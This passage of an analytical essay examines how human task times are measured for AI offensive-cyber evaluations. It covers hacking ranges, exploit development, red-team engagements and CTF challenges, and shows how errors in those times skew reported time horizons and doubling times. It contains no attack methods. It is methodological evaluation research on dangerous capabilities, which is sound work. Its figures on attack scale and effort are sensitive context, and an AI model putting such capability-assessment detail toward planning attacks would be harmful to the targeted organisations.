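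Irregular doesn't convert its scores into hours. But if a step's length were proportional to e^s − 1, the logarithmic part of the formula would add up the lengths of the steps, and adding P/5 to the logarithm would multiply that sum by roughly e^(P/5). Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation's planning score of 4.2 would make it about 2.3 times as long as its steps combined. The highest planning score, 10, would make it about 7.4 times as long.

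These multipliers depend on an untested conversion, so evaluators shouldn't apply them to real stage times. The formula's structure is more useful because it makes planning time grow with the work instead of adding a fixed number of hours. Evaluators could measure the planning factor on tasks short enough to time both whole and in separate stages. If one group completes a task in 10 hours and another group's times for the separate stages add up to 6, the factor is about 1.7. The factor may differ for an 80-hour operation, since people have more chances to make mistakes and more to remember.

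The missing work also affects how to interpret an AI system that stops partway. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that when a model stalls on a range, its progress alone doesn't show whether the next step was too hard or the model failed to sustain its plan. Crediting the model with the expert hours for the steps it finished assumes an expert would have needed no extra planning to complete those steps.

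### When a solver finds a shorter route

Adding up the stage times can also overestimate a task's length if solvers can skip part of the intended attack, as in Zero Energy. CAISI says The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, but that doesn't rule out shorter ones.

Suppose a range's stages add up to 20 hours, but an unnoticed weakness lets an expert finish in 8. The median time is 20 hours if four in ten experts find the weakness, but 8 hours if six in ten do. The mean falls only from 15.2 hours to 12.8. If the evaluator uses the median, a small difference in who attempts the range can therefore more than halve its task time.

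Timing the stages separately can't reveal this weakness, because nobody gets the chance to skip a stage. The evaluator has to let at least a few experts attack the range without telling them the intended route. If some of them find a shortcut, the evaluator can either close it or give each route its own time. With separate times, an AI system that took the shortcut would get credit for an 8-hour attack. This is a better measure than adding up the times for the steps it completed, which would leave out any time needed to find the shortcut.

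The two errors can cancel out, but they may not. A designer who leaves out 15 hours of exploration and overlooks a shortcut that saves 15 hours would get the right total. The stages would still describe people's work inaccurately, and fixing only one of the mistakes would make the total wrong by 15 hours.

### How long it takes to develop an exploit

Records of real work include the exploration that a list of stages leaves out. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart analysed a collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and their exploits. Once researchers had found an exploitable vulnerability, they took a median of 22 days to develop a fully functioning exploit.

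The 22 days are elapsed time. One person working on nothing else, at forty hours a week, would have put in about 126 hours, enough for a multi-week task. If they had split their time equally among three projects, they would have put in about 42 hours on this one, well short of the 80-hour threshold. Two people working on it full-time would have put in about 250 person-hours.

The figure also leaves out the time researchers spent on vulnerabilities they gave up on, because the data only cover exploits that exist. It doesn't include the time needed to find the vulnerability either, which could be longer than the time needed to exploit it if the product is well tested. The "thousands of nights" in the title refers to the 6.9 years that a zero-day exploit and its vulnerability survived on average before becoming publicly known, not to time spent working.

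The 22-day median is most relevant to tests that also start from a known vulnerability, such as ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 software. CAISI reports that the most cyber-capable models built exploits that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41. We can't count each of these exploits as 22 days of human work, because Ablon and Bogart's exploits attacked many kinds of software, often with weaker protections than a modern browser has, and the models may have solved the easier half of the benchmark. The median shows that exploit development often takes weeks, but it can't provide a task time for any particular vulnerability.

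### How long tests and research projects last

A penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks of elapsed time, which the client and the testers agree on before the work begins. Testers who take control of the network on the second day generally keep looking for other weaknesses, and those who haven't taken control by the last day stop anyway. The length of the contract therefore depends more on the client's budget than on the difficulty of the network, and it may include time for writing the report.

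Red teams imitate a real attacker, often without the knowledge of the client's security staff, and their engagements last longer. EU rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require such tests at financial firms to have an active phase of at least 12 weeks. One person working full-time for 12 weeks would put in 480 hours, but a red team's hours may differ because the team may spend days waiting for an employee to open an email, work slowly to avoid detection, or split the work among several people. An engagement may also last 12 weeks only because the rules require it.

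The firms that carry out these tests probably have much better data. Consultants often charge by the day, so their invoices could show how many person-days each engagement took. Red teams also tend to keep logs so that clients can later trace their actions. An evaluator could ask for the hours each person had worked when the team first reached a defined goal, such as control of the server that manages passwords. Engagements in which the team never reached the goal would count as censored times. Clients would have to agree to share the data, and those that agreed might have better-defended networks than most.

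Vulnerability researchers sometimes describe their own projects, including failed approaches that a contract or an invoice wouldn't show. Ian Beer, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, wrote in *An iOS zero-click radio proximity exploit odyssey* (2020) that he had spent six months on an attack that could take over nearby iPhones by radio, without their owners doing anything. He worked alone, so the team size is known. At forty hours a week, six months would be about 1,040 hours, or 13 times the multi-week threshold. But he was working from home during a pandemic lockdown with his children around him, so his active time could have been considerably less.

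Accounts like this are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to write at length about an unusually difficult success than about a routine exploit or six months of work that produced nothing. Beer's project shows that one person can complete an offensive task of this length, but not how long such an attack would take a typical expert.

At the far end of the scale, *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems* estimates that an attack on a government department or critical infrastructure requires at least 10,000 hours of human labour, the equivalent of ten people working full-time for 25 weeks. The work includes reconnaissance, writing new malicious software and acquiring computers around the world, and different people can do much of it at the same time. The 10,000 hours therefore describe the size of an organisation's project, and the longest connected piece of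 work for one expert could be far shorter.

### Time inside a network

Security companies' dwell times come from real attacks and cover many victims, but they are a poor measure of task time because they include idle time and begin and end at the wrong points.

An intruder's time inside the network is counted from when they get in, so it leaves out the work of getting in. It ends when someone detects them, whether or not they have achieved their goal. Suppose one intruder copies the files they want by the end of the second day and is detected on day 40, while another is caught on the third day, halfway through. Their times inside the network are 40 days and 3 days. But the attack took the first intruder 2 days and would have taken the second more than 3, which reverses the order.

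Changes in these times can be just as misleading. If companies install better monitoring, they catch intruders sooner, and the average time inside falls even though the attacks take as much work as before. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, also lowers the average because the attackers announce themselves. Intruders who are never caught don't appear in the figures, and they may be the most skilled.

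An investigator who reconstructs an intrusion from system logs could estimate the task time more closely by adding up the periods in which the intruder issued commands. This would exclude idle weeks, but also any work the intruder did on their own computer. For example, an intruder might copy a program from the victim's network, spend 60 hours finding a flaw in it, and then return to use the exploit. The victim's logs might show only a few minutes of activity.

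## How errors in task times change claims about AI

Once every task has a time, an evaluator fits a curve for each AI system, uses the curve to find the system's horizon, and calculates how fast the horizons grow. Some errors in the times cancel out, but others change the published growth rate by a factor of two.

### The fitted curve

Let t be the task time and h the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics problems, uses a formula equivalent to this one:

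success probability = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The positive number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/4, so β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, and

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

If β is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refits METR's data and gets a β above 1 for only one of the ten frontier models in the newer release. For the other nine, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

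### When every time is off by the same factor

If every recorded time is c times the true one, the curve keeps its shape but moves along the time axis, so both horizons are c times too long. The doubling time doesn't change, because the ratios between systems' horizons stay the same.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that different conventions for summarising human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

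A constant error still changes forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given task length. If every task time is off by a factor of c, the forecast date moves by log₂(c) doubling times. Peters projected that a 6-minute horizon would grow to a full week in a little over five years. With a doubling time of exactly five months, it would take 3.6 years to reach a 40-hour working week and 4.5 years to reach the 168 hours of a calendar week. If all his task times were ten times too short, the horizon would already be an hour, and both dates would come about 17 months sooner.

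### When the error depends on the length of the task

Now suppose the recorded time is a·t^γ, where t is the true time. If γ is below 1, the recorded times are compressed, so a task that is really ten times as long as another looks less than ten times as long. Substituting into the formula gives

recorded horizon = a × h^γ

Each time the true horizon doubles, the recorded horizon grows only by a factor of 2^γ, so the recorded doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ.

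If experts move every estimate halfway towards a usual time of 2 hours on a logarithmic scale, γ is 0.5. Suppose the true horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, rising from 2 hours to 32 in 16 months. The recorded horizon rises only from 2 hours to 8, so the evaluator reports a doubling time of eight months.

You can't detect this error from the quality of the fit, because the logarithm of the recorded time is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the true time. The curve predicts successes and failures exactly as well as it would with the true times. However, the fitted slope is β/γ instead of β, which makes the curve look steeper. With a true β of 1 and a γ of 0.5, the 50% horizon appears to be twice the 80% horizon instead of four times.

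Time limits can compress the scale further. In the earlier example with an eight-hour limit, averaging only the successful runs gave a slope of 0.38 for measured times against true times on a logarithmic scale. On tasks like those, a true doubling time of four months would appear to be ten and a half months.

First-solve times can have the opposite effect, because they tend to understate how long easy challenges take more than hard ones. Suppose a 40-minute challenge has a first-solve time of 2 minutes, while a 25-hour challenge has the correct time. If the error changes steadily between them, γ is about 1.8, and a true doubling time of four months appears as 2.2 months. A bias towards short times can make AI look less capable on a given date and make its progress look faster than it is.

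### When the errors are random

Random errors in task times flatten the curve. Some tasks recorded as 1 hour really take 10 minutes and others take 6 hours, so the system's success rate on these tasks averages over easy and hard ones. A flatter curve has a smaller β and a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

Zhao distinguishes two kinds of random error, which affect the 50% horizon differently. In classical error, the recorded times scatter around the true ones, as happens when an evaluator times one randomly chosen expert on each task. In Berkson error, the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as happens when an evaluator replaces raw estimates with the values on a fitted correction line, provided the line is right on average.

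Suppose a suite's true task times are lognormal, with a median of 1 hour and a standard deviation of 2 in natural log units. The random errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. An AI system has a β of 1 and a true 50% horizon of 8 hours.

| | No error | Berkson error | Classical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
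| True doubling time of four months appears as | 4 months | 4 months | 3.2 months |

Classical error raises the 50% horizon because many of the tasks with the longest recorded times have times that are too long by chance. The system solves more of these tasks than it would if they really took that long. The effect grows as the horizon moves further from the middle of the suite, so progress also looks faster.

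An expert who is unsure and shades each guess towards the usual time may correct for this. In the example, shading with a γ of 0.8 turns classical error into Berkson error, so the effects of the error and the shading on the doubling time cancel. Shading more than that makes the doubling time too long. An evaluator therefore can't tell from compressed estimates whether the trend is biased without also knowing how uncertain the experts were.

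METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the fitting method lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% ones. Removing classical error from the example would do the same. METR is least certain about noise in the task times and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of fitting method.

Only very large random errors in task times would make a steep curve look almost flat. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of ordinary office work, found a slope of −0.27, much shallower than the −1.08 in earlier work on time horizons. To test whether errors in task times could explain the difference, the study simulated data with the steeper slope and added more and more random error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical recorded time was wrong by a factor of 5.5. By comparison, timing a single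 expert whose σ is 1 gives a typical error of a factor of 2.

Tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI, so even a perfect record of human times would leave some scatter. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that this scatter shifts 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. The size of the shift depends on whether the horizon describes a task of typical difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length, which might be unusually hard. A commenter on the post who had done a similar calculation suspected that part of their disagreement with Moss came from estimated task times, which add more noise.

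### Comparing the published horizons

The main published horizons for hacking tasks range from minutes to half a day, but they also differ in almost every other respect.

| Study | Success level | AI systems | Limits on the AI | Source of human times | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, May 2025 | 50% | Agents entered in Cyber Apocalypse | Chosen by each AI team | Median of the top 1% of human teams, from first access | About 1 hour |
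| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Best models, including o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | One attempt, with 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, plus first-solve times | About 6 minutes |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 | 2 million tokens | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.1 and 3.2 hours |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 million tokens | The same | 10.5 hours |
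| AISI, 2026 | 80% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million tokens | Timed runs for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 16 minutes |

AISI's 16 minutes is an 80% horizon, so it may only look closer to Peters's result than to Lyptus's. If β is between 0.6 and 1, the same model's 50% horizon would be between about 1 hour and 2 hours 40 minutes.

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 because of a larger token budget, so errors in the human times can't explain the rise. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, using five times as many tokens had the same effect as ten months of progress. Errors in the human times could still distort the size of the increase. With a γ of 0.5, the true horizon would have grown more than elevenfold instead of 3.4-fold. If the published ranges are right, the study's longest task takes about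 7 hours, and the 10.5-hour figure would be an extrapolation of the curve.

Progress in AI explains only part of the 31-fold difference between Peters's 6-minute horizon and Lyptus's 3.1-hour horizon. The strongest models in the two studies came out about ten months apart, and at Lyptus's rate, horizons would grow 3.4-fold in that time. The remaining factor of about nine would come from differences in human times, tasks and the limits placed on the AI.

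Peters doubted the accuracy of his first-solve times, and a tenfold error in them would be large enough to change claims about AI. But *BRIDGE* provides some evidence against an error that large. It estimated how difficult each Cybench task was for AI from which models had solved it, then converted that difficulty into hours using METR's tasks and their human times. For 92.3% of the Cybench tasks, the converted time was between half and twice the first-solve time. A Cybench task first solved in 30 minutes was therefore usually about as hard for AI as a METR task that takes a person between 15 minutes and an hour.

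If the typical expert needed five hours for that challenge, AI would have to be far better at CTF challenges than at METR's tasks of the same length. This is possible, since Cybench's solutions are public and may be in the training data. But Peters also limited the AI in ways that could have shortened his horizons even if the human times were correct. On Cybench, a model had one attempt and at most 25 tool calls, such as running a command. For the longest challenge, that is about one call for each hour the first human team took.

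Limits in how the AI agents were set up also affect Palisade's result. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports that about two-thirds of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade's own agents weren't designed to do. Those agents solved between two and five challenges each, while the best outside agent solved 20. A better setup would have produced a longer horizon from the same human times. By contrast, changing the share of top human teams counted as experts left the horizon at a similar order of magnitude.

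Researchers could separate the effect of human times from the other differences between Peters's study and Lyptus's, because Peters published his evaluation logs and Lyptus published its task data. For the tasks that both studies used, researchers could replace Peters's times with Lyptus's and fit the curves again. Any change in the horizons would then come from the human times alone. Both studies also tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so researchers could compare those models' results under each setup to see how much the limits on the AI mattered.

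### Comparing the doubling times

Doubling times are often more robust than horizons because a constant error in the human times cancels out. The published figures are as follows.

| Study | Period covered | Success level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Models from 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus | Models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
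| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's software results, fitted by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The recent figures agree fairly well, but Peters and Lyptus differ by a factor of two over the period since 2019. Much of the difference seems to come from the shortest horizons. Extrapolating back from 6 minutes at five months per doubling gives GPT-2, released in 2019, a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, shorter than any task Peters used. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds.

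Differences in the human times could produce this disagreement. If Lyptus's time scale were compressed relative to Peters's with a γ of about 0.5, a doubling time of five months on Peters's scale would become 9.8 months on Lyptus's. But the studies also used different models and tasks. Peters recorded zeros for the two oldest models on CTF challenges without running them, which could have made early horizons shorter and later growth look faster.

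AISI's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026. If AISI used the same human times for both estimates, an error with the same γ across the whole scale can't explain the fall, because it would have changed both estimates by the same factor. Stronger compression among short tasks than among long ones could explain it, since newer models would then be advancing along a less compressed part of the scale. An actual acceleration or the small number of models behind each estimate could also explain it.

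To check how much the 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range doesn't account for errors in the human times, which were the same in every run. If γ were 0.8, the true figure would be 3.8 months, which is outside the range. The slope of 1.24 in the earlier eight-task example corresponds to about that much compression.

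Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's results changes AISI's fit for software tasks only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0 months. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

### Why the latest horizons have no firm upper bound

An evaluator can estimate a system's time horizon only if the system fails often enough on the longer tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the 2.5-million-token limit.

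Six successes are evidence against a short horizon, but they can't rule out a long one, because a longer horizon always makes six successes more likely. Suppose all six tasks take 12 hours, β is 1 and the results are independent. A system with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would then solve all six 9% of the time. That rises to 56% for a horizon of 120 hours and 94% for 1,200 hours.

Running the same six tasks again adds little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an AI system attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard fit would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. A system that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so the evaluator needs more long tasks rather than more attempts.

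AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it also means the latest horizons understate what the models can do with a larger budget.

METR's estimates on its own tasks are also uncertain. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, which is about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.2 months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and much of the interval lies above that. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian treated this May result as the last point on METR's plot.

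Adding long tasks narrows the confidence interval around a model's time horizon. METR reports that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on its original suite and 2.3 times on the revised suite, which has more long tasks. But most of those tasks have estimated rather than measured times. If the estimates for long tasks are all too short by the same factor, adding more of them narrows the interval without making it more accurate.

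AISI's error bands similarly leave out any bias that all the human times share. AISI calculates the bands by resampling both the tasks and the runs a thousand times. Each sample contains a different mix of tasks whose times are too long or too short, so the bands capture some of the random error in human times.

### How well human time predicts AI success

All of these results depend on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is false for many individual tasks. For example, in the competition studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, about 92% of AI agents solved a logic challenge that 44% of human teams solved.

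A few studies have measured the relationship across many hacking tasks. Peters reports a McFadden pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40 for his fitted curves. This statistic measures how much better a curve predicts success than a model that gives every task the same chance of success, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect prediction. Peters notes that values in this range usually count as a good fit.

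However, his tasks range from typing a terminal command to breaking a cipher. Human time could predict success well across that range just because commands take less time than CTF challenges, even if it can't predict which of two challenges is harder. Most of the human times were also estimates made with help from a language model, so they may partly reflect what is hard for language models.

*BRIDGE* reports a separate result for CTF challenges. The difficulty it inferred from AI results predicted Cybench's first-solve times with an R² of 0.45 (a correlation of about 0.67), compared with an R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks. The fit may be weaker partly because first-solve times are much noisier than timed runs.

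The Cybench result also excludes every task that no model solved, which probably removes most of the longest ones. If the typical prediction is within a factor of two but the R² is only 0.45, the remaining times can't vary much. Correlations are usually weaker over a narrow range, so the relationship across all of Cybench could be stronger. But claims about long operations depend most on the excluded tasks.

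Even on METR's suite, human time doesn't predict difficulty for AI equally well at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of the suite's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

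Peters's 6-minute horizon falls in that range. Most of METR's tasks aren't about hacking, so these data can't show whether hacking tasks follow a similar pattern. If they do, the tenfold gap between his result and an hour might reflect only a modest difference in ability, and a small change in the tasks or test conditions could have changed his horizon substantially.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship between task time and difficulty for AI above 30 minutes to continue for tasks longer than METR's. If difficulty levels off after 30 hours, horizons could suddenly grow much faster even if the systems improve no faster than before, and if it rises more steeply, horizons could stall. Evaluators would need results on long tasks to detect either change, because a straight line can fit the existing tasks equally well either way.

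The source of the human times can also affect conclusions about how AI systems fail. Some researchers have inferred from the shape of METR's curves that an AI system's risk of failing per unit of task time declines as the system gets further into a task, which would be a reason to expect success on very long tasks. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape even if the risk were constant or rising. He then used repeated runs, which contain more information. Under his assumptions, the data for nine of ten frontier models in METR's newer release counted against a constant or declining risk. When he used only the tasks with timed human runs, this was true of none of the ten. Errors in the human times could explain the change, as could differences between the timed and untimed tasks.

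AISI responds to such objections by arguing that timed human runs are more objective than the alternatives. This is a good argument for the timed runs, because another evaluator can hire different experts, repeat the measurement and see how much the results differ. It is a weaker argument for AISI's suite as a whole, since most of its task times are estimates.

Human solve times are an objective measure of difficulty, but they can be poor predictors of AI success. Difficulty scores calculated from AI results would predict it better, but they have no meaning outside the test. AISI sometimes uses difficulty tiers instead. Its comparison of open and closed models, for example, uses tiers from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Tiers avoid false precision about hours, but a doubling time can't be calculated from them.

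Human task times matter less for comparing AI systems with one another than for expressing their progress in hours. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each system and rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons. The rescaled scores and the horizons agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The order of the systems and the rough shape of the trend therefore depend mainly on which tasks each system solves.
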